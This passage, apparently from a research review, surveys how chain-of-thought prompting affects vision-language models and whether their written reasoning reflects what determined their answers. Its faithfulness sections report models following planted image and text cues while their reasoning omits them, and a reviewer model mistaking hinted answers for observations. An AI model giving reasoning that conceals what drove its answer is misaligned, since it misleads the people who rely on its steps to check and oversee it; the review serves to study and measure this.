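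Later work has concentrated on spatial questions, such as which of two objects is nearer. Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, tested 17 models on 13 sets of such questions and found that step-by-step reasoning lowered scores by an average of 3%, though the effect varied a lot. Qwen2.5-VL-7B dropped from 83.78% to 76.09% on the three-dimensional part of the CV-Bench benchmark but rose from 55.38% to 57.11% on 3DSRBench. The study also included eight reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and seven scored lower than that model did when it answered directly.

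Six of those eight reasoning models did slightly better when the prompt didn't ask them to think first. GThinker did far worse, falling from 62.52% to 39.38%, because it often produced malformed output without its usual prompt. Removing the prompt a model was trained on can evidently hurt performance more than the reasoning does.

Step-by-step prompts barely changed the average scores of OpenAI's models, with effects ranging from +0.50 points (GPT-4o) to −1.23 (GPT-5 nano). Kancheti and colleagues suspect that shorter reasoning protects these models, since GPT-5 mini wrote about 350 characters of reasoning while an open Qwen3 model wrote about 3,600. But GPT-5 models also reason in text that users don't see, so the count for GPT-5 mini may leave out some of its reasoning.

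### How a misreading reaches the answer

The usual explanation for these losses is that later reasoning steps build on an early mistake in describing the image. The model describes the image near the start, and each later step draws on both the image and the text so far. As the text grows, it takes more of the model's attention, and nothing prompts the model to look at the image again. The counting example fits this explanation, since the final answer was just the length of a faulty list.

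Jin and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini break mathematics and logic problems into smaller questions, called probes, to find where models fail. Visual probes require looking at the picture, for example to spot which shapes are similar, while textual probes require only facts already taken from it, for example to solve the resulting equation. Human reviewers judged 93.0% of a sample of the mathematics probes and 88.5% of a sample of the logic probes to be sound. Models scored about 20% lower on visual probes than on textual ones, and their visual scores correlated more strongly with their scores on the full problems.

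The visual part is therefore the bottleneck, but misreading the picture is not the only way models fail at it. The researchers also sorted failed answers by hand and found that in more than 80% of the failures on logic problems, the model had seen the picture correctly but reasoned wrongly about it. A model can also misread a picture and still answer correctly. In *Do You See Me*, Kanade and Ganu (2025) found visual errors in 29% of one leading model's correct answers, so accuracy alone undercounts misreadings.

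Jin and colleagues then divided each piece of reasoning into ten equal parts and had GPT-4.1 mark two kinds of reflection. Verbal reflection, in which the model questions its own logic, peaked in the middle. Visual reflection, in which it questions its reading of the image, declined steadily from the start. The decline isn't necessarily a fault, since a person solving a geometry problem also looks at the figure mostly at the beginning. The counts cover only what the model writes, which may differ from what drives its answer.

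Measurements of attention also support this. In Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, an open reasoning model, attention shifted from the image to the model's own text as the reasoning got longer. Part of that shift is arithmetic, as with long sets of examples, because total attention is fixed and longer text tends to take a larger share of it.

### Attention to the wrong part of the picture

A model can also pay plenty of attention to an image and look in the wrong place. Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim*, used questions from TextVQA for which the part of the picture containing the answer was known. They measured focus as a ratio:

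focus = (average attention per image token in the relevant region) / (average attention per image token in the whole image)

A value of 2 means that the relevant region gets twice the average attention. Values were higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Prompts that asked for reasoning produced lower values and lower accuracy than prompts for a direct answer. A prompt that steered the model towards the relevant region produced the highest values and improved accuracy. However, these values come from the last token of the question, before the model had written any reasoning. They show that the wording of the prompt scatters attention, but not whether attention drifts as the reasoning goes on.

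Their remedy, VRGA, works on attention heads, the units in a model that each compute their own attention weights. It selects heads that attend strongly to the image and concentrate on a few places in it, uses them to locate the relevant region, then strengthens their attention to that region while the model generates text. When the researchers blocked these heads' attention to the image, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on TextVQA fell from 87.64% to 24.31%, while blocking the same number of random heads lowered it only to 83.38%.

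Strengthening these heads had a much smaller effect than blocking them. Peng and colleagues strengthened them in four Qwen models and measured accuracy on three benchmarks. Accuracy rose in ten of the twelve comparisons and fell in two. Nine of the gains were two points or less, and the other was 7.3 points. VRGA requires no training, but it does require access to the model's internals.

### Changing the picture after the model has described it

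Attention maps show which parts of an image a model attends to, but not whether attending to the image again would change its answer. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (Zhang, 2026) tested this in 15 open models with 2 to 38 billion parameters by changing the image or the text and recording the effect on the answer. Every question was about spatial relations and had two possible answers, and the prompted reasoning was short, at most 512 tokens.

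Step-by-step reasoning significantly lowered accuracy in six of eight models, by 1.4 to 9.2 points. Showing the image again after the reasoning recovered at most 0.8 points, which suggests that loss of image information was not the main cause. Neutral filler of the same length, placed in a separate conversation turn from the answer, changed accuracy by at most 2.3 points, so length alone doesn't seem to explain the larger drops. Zhu and colleagues' TVC method carries image information into later stages of the reasoning. Zhang's result suggests that such methods would do little for short reasoning, though they may still help when a model writes thousands of tokens.

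Another test used 151 photographs with questions about left and right, so mirroring a photograph reversed the correct answer. When seven of the models answered directly, mirroring moved their answers by 69.6 points on average, where 100 would mean that they always followed the image. When Zhang gave each model its own earlier reasoning, without the conclusion, and mirrored the photograph again, the effect fell to 3.4 points. Once a model had written, for example, that the cup was to the left of the plate, it answered from that sentence almost regardless of the picture. In 125 cases the written relation was false even for the original photograph, and the models corrected none of them.

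When the reasoning is short, the image remains available but hardly affects the answer once the model has described it. The correct information may still be present inside the model. In three models, a simple classifier could read the true front-to-back order of two shapes from the model's internal activations at the point where the text named a relation, with a balanced accuracy of 88% to 93%.

Because each question has only two answers, the effect of reasoning comes down to a short formula:

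accuracy with reasoning = W × T + (1 − W) × (1 − F)

Here W is the share of written relations that are true. T is how often the answer agrees with a true relation, and F is how often it agrees with a false one. A model whose answer always agrees with the relation it wrote has T = F = 1, so its accuracy is W. Reasoning then helps if W is higher than the model's accuracy when it answers directly, and hurts if W is lower.

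On drawings of two overlapping shapes, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell from 82.1% when it answered directly to 61.9% when it reasoned first. Only 61.5% of the relations it wrote were true, and its answers followed nearly all of them. Molmo-7B-D, by contrast, often failed to use true relations it had written. On another set of drawings, it wrote true relations 93.0% of the time, above its direct accuracy of 88.2%. But it answered in line with a true relation only 79% of the time, so its accuracy with reasoning was 75.1%. It struggled most with reversed questions. When Zhang inserted the true statement that F was in front of K, Molmo answered "Is K behind F?" correctly only 17.1% of the time.

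In the set on which Qwen3-VL-8B did so badly, the front shape was always the larger one, a clue that models could use when answering directly. But large losses also occurred on natural images. On 600 CV-Bench questions about depth, Phi-3.5-Vision fell from 76.3% to 53.3%, while six other models changed by between −8.0 and +3.0 points. On a broader set of 767 questions about natural images, the net changes for seven models ranged from −3.1 to +1.3 points, none of them statistically clear. Reasoning also had benefits. Many of the models tended to answer that whatever is lower in the picture is closer. Writing out the steps weakened this tendency in all 13 open models that Zhang tested for it, and several models improved on drawings where it was misleading.

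The newest models in the study did not lose accuracy. The table shows results for six commercial models on a hard set of overlapping shapes, which included thin overlaps, blur and low contrast. For the last column, Zhang again kept each model's own reasoning fixed and swapped the image for one with the opposite answer.

| Model | Direct, % correct | With written steps, % correct | Effect of swapping the image, points |
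|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.7 | 96.9 | 92.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.3 | 93.2 | 90.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.2 | 84.7 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 77.4 | 78.8 | 1.3 |
| HY4 | 69.2 | 70.9 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 61.0 | 59.4 | 2.7 |

Gemini, GPT and Claude answered from the new image, while the other three kept to the text they had written. This may not reflect a difference between the models, because Zhang had turned reasoning off for Qwen, HY4 and DeepSeek in the swap test, whereas Claude, and GPT in nearly every case, reasoned again before answering. The test also differs from use in a product, where the picture stays the same and the risk is that the model makes a mistake. On 17 questions, Claude Opus 5.5 had misstated a relation in the original image, and it did not reliably correct the error. Zhang concludes that in the swap test Claude had detected a changed picture rather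 than an error in its own reasoning.

### When the evidence is missing from the picture

A dependable model should decline to answer if the picture doesn't contain the information needed. Jin and colleagues covered the crucial parts of images with mosaic blocks and retested reasoning models on the same problems. The models' output expressed doubt about both the image and the reasoning more often than before, but the models seldom declined to answer. The study doesn't report a refusal rate, so the size of the problem is unclear. Still, if a product treats phrases like "let me double-check the image" as a warning, a confident answer would often follow the warning.

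In a more extreme test, Kancheti and colleagues replaced every image with a plain grey rectangle and added the option "Cannot determine from the image", which was now always correct. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose it 76.41% of the time when it answered directly, but only 43.4% of the time when it reasoned first. GThinker chose it 5.55% of the time. Another model, ViGoRL, was asked where a cave was in relation to some trees. It gave coordinates for both on the blank image and concluded that the cave was below the trees.

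ViGoRL's standard prompt includes an instruction to pick the most relevant option when the correct answer is unclear, which may have contributed to its poor result. That can't be the full explanation, because GThinker's prompt has no such instruction and its result was worse.

Newer models do much better on blank images. When Zhang gave the six commercial models a grey image in place of two overlapping shapes, five said in at least 99.3% of replies that the shapes were absent. The sixth, Gemini 4 Argon, was the most accurate on real images but described nonexistent faint shapes in 9.3% of replies on one set of questions and 17.3% on another. A fully grey image is easier to notice than a mosaic over one crucial detail, so this result doesn't show how these models would handle an invoice with a smudged total.

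### Cropping and zooming

If reasoning goes wrong because the model stops using the picture, one response is to make it look again. OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, popularized this approach as "thinking with images". Partway through its reasoning, the model writes a command that names a region of the picture. Software crops and enlarges that region and returns it as a new image, and the model continues reasoning with both images. Jin and colleagues describe a case in which a mosaic hid the key detail of a picture. o3 zoomed in on the blocks, found nothing legible and declined to answer. In another case, it used a visual tool to locate the queens on a chessboard and then ran code to solve the puzzle.

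Giving a model tools is not enough to produce this behaviour. When Jin and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1 to use tools, it tended to pick text-based ones such as calculators. *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* (Shao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of giving image tools to a model without the right training. The table compares Qwen2.5-VL-7B with DeepEyes V2, an open model trained to crop images and run code. V\*Bench and HR-Bench-8K test how well models pick out small details in large pictures.

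| Set-up | V\*Bench | HR-Bench-8K | CV-Bench, 3D | ChartQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, direct answer | 80.63 | 68.62 | 84.83 | 86.36 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B with tools, no tool training | 62.83 | 50.00 | 68.67 | 47.60 |
| DeepEyes V2, trained with tools | 83.25 | 70.75 | 80.25 | 86.08 |

The untrained model lost 16 to 39 points. DeepEyes V2 gained two or three points on fine detail, scored the same on charts and did worse on three-dimensional relations. V\*Bench has only 191 questions, so DeepEyes V2's gain there is five more correct answers. DeepEyes V2 improved most clearly on CharXiv, a harder set of questions about scientific charts, where it scored 39.10% against 22.00% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

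It is also uncertain how much the enlarged picture contributes. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) proposes measuring this by starting from the model's performance without tools, then separating the answers that change when it calls a tool from those that change when it doesn't. Shao and colleagues cite work that attributes over 70% of the gains from tool-use training to the model's own ability, which would remain without the tool. They also cite an experiment in which replacing the cropped images with random noise lowered accuracy on V\*Bench by 0.52 points, or one question.

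In their own experiment, they trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same 65,000 examples of tool use. One received the cropped images as usual, while the other wrote the same kind of command but got back only a line of text saying that the image had been skipped. The version without the crops scored 1.39 points higher on average across six benchmarks. Leaving out the crops also cut response time by 29% to 46%. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from writing down where to look and what to look for.

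A weakness of this comparison is that neither kind of training produced an overall gain. On the same six benchmarks, the original model averaged 73.9% when it answered directly, against 71.2% for the version without crops and 69.8% for the version with them. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about systems in which zooming clearly helps.

Whether to keep the zoom tool also depends on who has to check the answer. *Tool-to-Self* (2026) trains a model to work without zooming and reports that it beat most of the tool-using methods on 13 benchmarks at a much lower running cost. But a visible crop shows a reviewer which part of the document an answer came from. This is useful only if the model used the crop, as *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) points out.

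### Describing the picture before solving the problem

An approach that takes fewer resources is to have the model describe the image carefully, then solve the problem from that description. This may suit questions about several images. Jin and colleagues noticed that models tended to describe each picture and then compare the descriptions, and accuracy on those questions went up. On single pictures, the results are mostly poor. Peng and colleagues tested CCoT, which includes a list of objects and their spatial relations in the reasoning, on three Qwen models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. It lowered accuracy in all eight comparisons they report. On HaloQuest, a test of whether models describe things that aren't there, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 66.67% to 51.08%. Another method, which inserts pieces of the image between the reasoning steps, also did worse than the unmodified model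 on all three benchmarks.

Zhang tried a stricter form of description, in which models filled in a fixed template with each object's name, its position and which one was in front. On the overlapping shapes, the template recovered 13.2 to 19.6 of the points that five models had lost by reasoning freely, but two of the five still did worse than when they answered directly. On a more balanced set of drawings, the models filled in the "front" field correctly for only 49.6% to 72.6% of the images, compared with about 50% for guessing. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's score fell by 10.1 points when it had to describe the picture without knowing the question.

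None of the prompt-time fixes in the study beat direct answering on average. Training looked more promising in a pilot with one model. Zhang held the written reasoning fixed, varied the image, and trained the model to give the answer the image supported. After training, the model again used natural photographs to answer, even when its written reasoning contradicted them.

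## Can the written reasoning be trusted to show how the answer was reached?

Operators who check a model's output often accept the answer if the written steps make sense. This is a weak test, because a model can write sensible steps for an answer it reached some other way. Suppose a model recalls that peacocks have two legs and writes, "I can see two legs, so the answer is two." The sentence would look the same if the model had counted the legs in the image. Researchers often rely on written steps too. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought also treated it as a way to interpret the model, as did 16 of 42 papers on medical AI.

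Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reflects what determined the answer, whether or not the reasoning is correct. If a model writes "the blurred digit looks like an 8" and reports a total of 181.00, the reasoning is faithful as long as that reading decided the total, even if the digit is really a 3. An operator can then look at the digit and correct it. If the reasoning is unfaithful, the operator will check something that didn't determine the total.

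### Planting a cue

Researchers can't directly observe what caused a model's answer, so they ask a question twice, the second time with a cue that favours one option but doesn't change the correct answer. If the model switches to that option, the cue probably caused the switch, and it should appear in the written reasoning if that reasoning is faithful.

disclosure rate = (answers that follow the cue and mention it) / (all answers that follow the cue)

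Studies differ on what counts as mentioning the cue. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) requires the model to name the cue as a reason for its answer. *Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) counts any explicit reference, even one that rejects the cue.

In one question, Rahimiakbar and colleagues ask Qwen2.5-VL-7B for the colour of an eight-sided polygon, and it correctly answers purple. They then add marks to the image that indicate option C, red, as the answer, but leave the polygon purple. The model now picks C, and its written reasoning describes the polygon as red without mentioning the marks, so an operator reading the steps would see what looks like a simple observation.

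The researchers tested 50 scenes that the model had answered correctly without cues, first with the marks alone and then with the marks and a misleading text hint.

| Cues | Gave the suggested wrong answer | Mentioned a cue when doing so | Mentioned no cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks in the image | 44 of 50 | 4 | 40 |
| Marks and a text hint | 49 of 50 | 43 | 6 |

The disclosure rate rose from 9% to 88%, but the model also made more errors. An error is easier to catch when the written steps mention the hint, though only if someone reads them and knows the hint was wrong.

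Asking for disclosure didn't reliably help either. Rahimiakbar and colleagues changed the prompt to ask the model to give visual evidence and acknowledge any cue. On 40 polygon scenes, the number of errors in which the model didn't mention a cue fell from six to zero, but it still gave the suggested wrong answer 39 times. Across 12 combinations of model and task, these unacknowledged errors increased in seven and decreased in three.

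### From expert opinions to leaked answers

Turpin and colleagues first showed in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, that a text-only model's written reasoning can omit something that changed its answer. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin's team added cues to the prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert, and these changed the models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. Another cue, described by Balasubramanian and colleagues, was to put the correct option first in every worked example. A team writing a few-shot prompt could create this pattern by accident, so it should vary the position of the correct answer.

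Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the test to reasoning models. According to Young, the researchers inserted six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, including a suggested answer, an answer in the question's metadata and a grading program that revealed the answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning was longer than faithful reasoning, so detail is not evidence that reasoning is faithful. These rates exclude answers that the hint didn't change, so Claude's 25% doesn't mean that three-quarters of its reasoning overall was false.

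Reasoning models still disclose what influenced their answers more often than ordinary models do. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59% of the time, against 7% for a non-reasoning DeepSeek model. In Young's test of 12 open reasoning models, disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Among the types of hint, the rate was lowest, at 35.5%, for those that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer.

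The two figures for DeepSeek-R1, 39% and 59%, probably differ because the studies used different cues and different ways of judging whether the model mentioned them. Young notes that three ways of judging the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The rates are best compared within a single study.

### Marks in the picture and hints in the text

Balasubramanian and colleagues extended the test to models that read images, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, using 100 questions about which of two objects was nearer. The text cues included a written hint and asterisks around an option. The image cues included a hint overlaid on the picture, a thicker box around one object and a change in which object was on the left. Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, disclosed cues far more often than the others, which almost never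 did. But even the models trained this way disclosed image cues less often than text cues, and they hardly ever mentioned box thickness or position.

The researchers suspect that a model's written reasoning is more likely to disclose reliance on a cue when that reliance seems reasonable. When models classified birds as water or land birds, their reasoning often cited the background as a factor. When they predicted a celebrity's hair colour, their reasoning often mentioned gender but never identified it as a basis for the prediction. If the researchers are right, written reasoning is least likely to disclose the influences a reviewer would most want to know about.

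The polygon test with both cues showed a similar gap. The model mentioned the text hint in 40 of the 49 errors and the image marks in only eight. Rahimiakbar and colleagues didn't test whether the model could identify the marks, so it may not have recognised them.

Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, found less difference between text and image hints. Most hints had similar effects in either form and were about as easy to detect from the reasoning. Their image hints were written sentences, which may be easier to mention than a thick box. This can't fully explain the disagreement, because Balasubramanian and colleagues found that models disclosed even written hints less often when they appeared in images.

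Sánchez Villegas and colleagues also had a second model review the reasoning. When they told the reviewer that there might have been a hint, it could often detect the hint's influence on reasoning models. When they asked only whether the answer came mainly from the image or the text, it did worse with those models, because their long, fluent reasoning made a hinted answer look like an observation. The second question is closer to the task operators face, since they rarely know in advance what might have misled a model.

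Newer commercial models also follow cues without mentioning them. The table shows how often three of them gave the wrong answer suggested by both an image cue and a text cue, on questions they had answered correctly without cues. "Silent" means that the explanation mentioned neither cue.

| Model | Polygons | Recoloured photographs | Art style and visual similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 12 of 34 (6 silent) | 0 of 48 | 19 of 22 (19 silent) |
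| claude-haiku-5-5 | 15 of 36 (2 silent) | 2 of 49 (0 silent) | 19 of 21 (4 silent) |
| gemini-3.5-flash-lite | 20 of 42 (0 silent) | not reported | not reported |

The samples are small, and Rahimiakbar and colleagues warn against ranking the models, because the test procedures differed. The results vary more by task than by model. GPT never followed the cues on the photographs but nearly always followed them on the art style and similarity tasks, where the right answer is harder to see. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) reports that large commercial models become highly susceptible to bias in the question when the visual evidence is weak. In a product, the visual evidence is weak in blurred and badly lit pictures, which are the ones that most need review.

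### Editing the evidence that a model cites

Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, tested whether a model's answer depends on the evidence its reasoning cites, whereas cue tests look for influences the reasoning leaves out. In one case, a model said it had identified a racket by its strings. An image editor replaced the strings with a solid surface, software checked that the rest of the picture had hardly changed, and the researchers asked again. The model gave the same answer and still cited the strings.

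A response passed if both the answer and the explanation fitted the edited picture, so an unchanged answer could pass if other visible evidence still supported it. On 300 image-question pairs about everyday scenes, driving and spatial relations, Gemini 2.5 Flash passed about 60% of the time, and the other five models passed 44% to 57%. Gemini's rate dropped to 53% or 54% when GPT-5.2 chose the edits and judged the responses, so the exact figures depend on the judge. A model may also fail because it misread the edited picture. Either way, an operator can't assume that a model detected the feature its explanation cites.

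### What reviewers get from the steps

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in a model's reasoning influence later ones. They removed single sentences from the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B and checked whether a later sentence changed when the model rewrote it. Eighty people then tried to pick the influential sentence from four options and were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The test may exaggerate the problem, because some influential sentences were filler. In one published question, the right choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step". Removing it changed what the model wrote next, but that doesn't show that the solution depended on it.

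In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) ran a test closer to quality checking. Participants judged DeepSeek-R1's answers to science and mathematics problems that most couldn't solve themselves. Half the answers were wrong. Each group of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation.

| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted, % | Wrong answers accepted, % |
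|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0 | 54.0 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0 | 51.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 |

People shown the full reasoning accepted more correct answers but were no better at catching wrong ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that the reasoning increases false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In their own figures, however, that share was lower with the reasoning (41.9%) than with no explanation (47.3%). People caught the most errors when shown arguments for and against, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the seven-point improvement is tentative.

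### When a model needs the steps

Most planted hints are so easy to use that a model can copy the answer without any working, so it doesn't need to write the hint down. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, made this argument in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B mathematics questions that they had consistently failed, and clues of varying difficulty. One clue was an email explaining that the answer was four more than the solution to a puzzle. In 21,272 runs, the clue was too complex for the model to use without written steps. METR found only three of these runs in which the model plausibly neither showed those steps nor mentioned the clue. The prompts pushed the models to use the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often.

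The result supports reading the steps when a task needs them, such as adding up twenty line items on an invoice. It gives less support for doing so in perception tasks, because a model can read a printed total, or copy a subtotal circled in pen, without writing any steps. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, also found that the length of task that models can complete without written steps has doubled roughly every year.

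Even when a model writes steps, it may have chosen its answer early. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues cut off the reasoning of 18 models after each step and measured which answer each model favoured. The models often favoured their final answer before the first step or within the first few steps, and later steps mostly reinforced it. Reasoning models gained more from later steps on mathematics problems, but on school science questions accuracy changed little after the start.

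Cue tests can also be too strict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. For example, the marks on the polygon scene might lead the model to write "red", and the answer might then follow from that word. Zhang's mirrored photographs showed that answers can closely follow a written description. In that case, the steps would show an operator how the model got from "red" to option C, but not why it wrote "red".

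### What a summary removes

Many operators never see the original reasoning. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appears to be a summary. If the summary doesn't mention a cue, the operator can't tell whether the original reasoning did. The summary may also omit the original wording and passing doubts. Balasubramanian and colleagues had only a summary of o4-mini's reasoning and suspected that they had missed some disclosures as a result.

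Someone who reads only the final answer can miss even more. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which open reasoning models followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them, words related to the hint appeared in the model's thinking but not in its visible answer. Another 32.4% had such words in both, and 11.8% had them in neither. Young searched for keywords, some as common as "source" and "evaluation", so long thinking could contain a match by chance. The figures also don't measure what a summary of the thinking would keep.

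### Using the steps to check an answer

Chain-of-thought prompting can improve a model's answers even when the written steps don't show how it reached them. A team can measure the improvement by comparing accuracy with and without the steps, whether or not the steps are faithful. To audit an answer, however, the operator has to check the statements in the steps against the source, not just read them.

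In the worked invoice, the goods come to 100.00, the tax is 21.00 and the total due is 121.00. The operator can find all three figures on the page, and software can check the sum. If the figures match the page and the sum is correct, the total is right regardless of how the model reached it. The operator cannot check a step such as "after examining the invoice carefully, I found the total".

Reasoning steps that contradict the answer are also worth flagging. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that models influenced by a cue sometimes reasoned towards the correct option, then abruptly chose another. These reversals were less common with image cues, so their absence doesn't rule out the influence of a misleading mark in the picture.

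## Do these prompts still help models that reason by default?

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, reviewed 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct answers. Chain-of-thought prompting raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a network, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. In the remaining categories, the average score rose only from 56.1 to 56.8.

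Their own tests of 14 models on 20 sets of questions showed the same pattern. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output. The steps helped mainly with calculation, and models did even better when they wrote only the plan and left the calculation to a separate program. This suggests checking invoice totals by having the model extract the line items and ordinary code add them up.

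Sprague and colleagues also noted that systems such as ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 already wrote out steps when given a reasoning problem, so asking for steps added less.

### Twenty-five attempts per question

In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) measured how much asking models to think step by step still helped in mid-2025. They used GPQA Diamond, which has 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and asked each model every question 25 times per prompt. One prompt asked for the answer without any explanation or thinking, and another said "Think step by step."

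Among five non-reasoning models, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised average accuracy by 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 11.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a statistically uncertain 4.4% for GPT-4o-mini. The strictest score, a repeat-success rate with k = 25, counts a question only if all 25 answers are right. On that score, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 10.1% and GPT-4o showed no significant change, but Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash got significantly worse. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell by 17.2%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash fell despite its large gain in average accuracy.

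Written steps can raise a model's average accuracy while lowering its strictest score, the share of questions it gets right on all 25 attempts. Suppose a model answering directly always gets 50 easy questions right and gets each of 50 hard ones right 10% of the time. Its average accuracy is 55%, and its strictest score is 50%. Now suppose written steps raise its success rate on the hard questions to 40% but lower it to 98% on the easy ones, because a longer answer leaves more room for mistakes. The average rises to 69%. But the chance of getting an easy question right 25 times in a row is 0.98²⁵, or about 60%, and for a hard question it is practically zero, so the strictest score falls to about 30%.

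How much this matters depends on the mix of inputs. A team whose invoices are nearly all easy would see accuracy fall from 100% to about 98% and would have few hard cases that benefit.

Asking reasoning models to reason step by step changed their average accuracy little. It rose by 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini, and fell by 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini's score for getting all 25 attempts right fell by 13.1%. Answers took 20% to 80% longer, an increase of about 10 to 20 seconds. Prompting for a direct answer doesn't reliably switch off built-in reasoning, so this comparison mostly measures the effect of asking for reasoning from models that already do it.

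Meincke and colleagues also sent the questions with no instruction about how to answer. Many of the non-reasoning models wrote out steps anyway, and asking them for steps made little difference. Telling such a model to "just provide the answer" can therefore do harm, because it discourages steps the model would otherwise write.

### Models that reason when told not to

Reasoning can help a model a lot even when asking for it adds little. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (November 2026) separated the two effects by comparing chain-of-thought answers with two kinds of direct answer. For a requested answer, they told the model to give only the final answer. For a forced answer, they wrote the opening of the reply and stopped the model after 16 more tokens, which left no room for reasoning.

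In one question, Qwen3-30B had to say what number to multiply 10 by to get the same result as dividing it by 2/3. Told to give only the answer, the model still explained that dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its reciprocal, and it correctly answered 3/2. When the researchers forced the answer, it wrote 10 × 3/2, which is wrong.

Models often wrote out their reasoning even when asked to answer directly. Across 29 open models with up to 35 billion parameters, 43% of the supposedly direct answers to mathematics questions ran past 16 tokens, and roughly two-thirds of those long answers contained a real reasoning step. Even when the prompt forbade showing any working "under any circumstances", a third of the answers were long. Of the 20 published comparisons that Ariel and colleagues reviewed, 16 did nothing to stop the model from writing out its reasoning in the direct condition. The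 Wharton study also asked for direct answers without enforcing the request.

If long requested answers score like chain-of-thought answers and short ones score like forced answers, the distortion has a simple form:

gain over requested answers ≈ (1 − w) × gain over forced answers

Here w is the share of requested answers that are long. Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship model run with its reasoning mode off, gave long answers to 79% of 398 competition mathematics problems. Chain-of-thought prompting raised its accuracy by 16.0 points over forced answers, so the formula predicts a gain of 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points, over requested answers. The measured gain was 2.7 points.

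The request thus raised this model's score by about three points, while the reasoning raised it by up to sixteen. The sixteen-point figure may be too high, because cutting a reply short can disrupt a model in other ways. The benefit of reasoning also varied by task. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, the median gain from chain-of-thought prompting was only 0.7 points.

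The same study found that few-shot prompts can lower accuracy by discouraging reasoning. Adding five solved arithmetic problems that showed only the answers cut the share of long replies from 43.7% to 4.0%. When answers were requested, the examples lowered accuracy by 5.67 points on average. When answers were forced, so that the model couldn't reason with or without examples, they raised it by 2.87 points. The examples themselves helped a little, but they also led the models to answer in a few words, and the loss of reasoning lowered accuracy more than the examples raised it. A prompt like the first few-shot invoice prompt, in which each example ends in a bare total, could have this effect if the total has to be calculated. Built-in reasoning should reduce the risk because it takes place before the visible answer, but it was switched off in all of these models.

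### Examples that mainly fix the format

Examples can instead include the reasoning, as in the original chain-of-thought prompts. In Kojima and colleagues' 2022 tests on the GSM8K word problems, such examples worked better than just asking the model to think step by step. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025, revised January 2026), Cheng, Pan and colleagues tested whether examples still had this advantage. They used open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, among others, on GSM8K and the harder MATH benchmark. They asked for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed final answer in every prompt, so the prompts differed only in whether they included examples.

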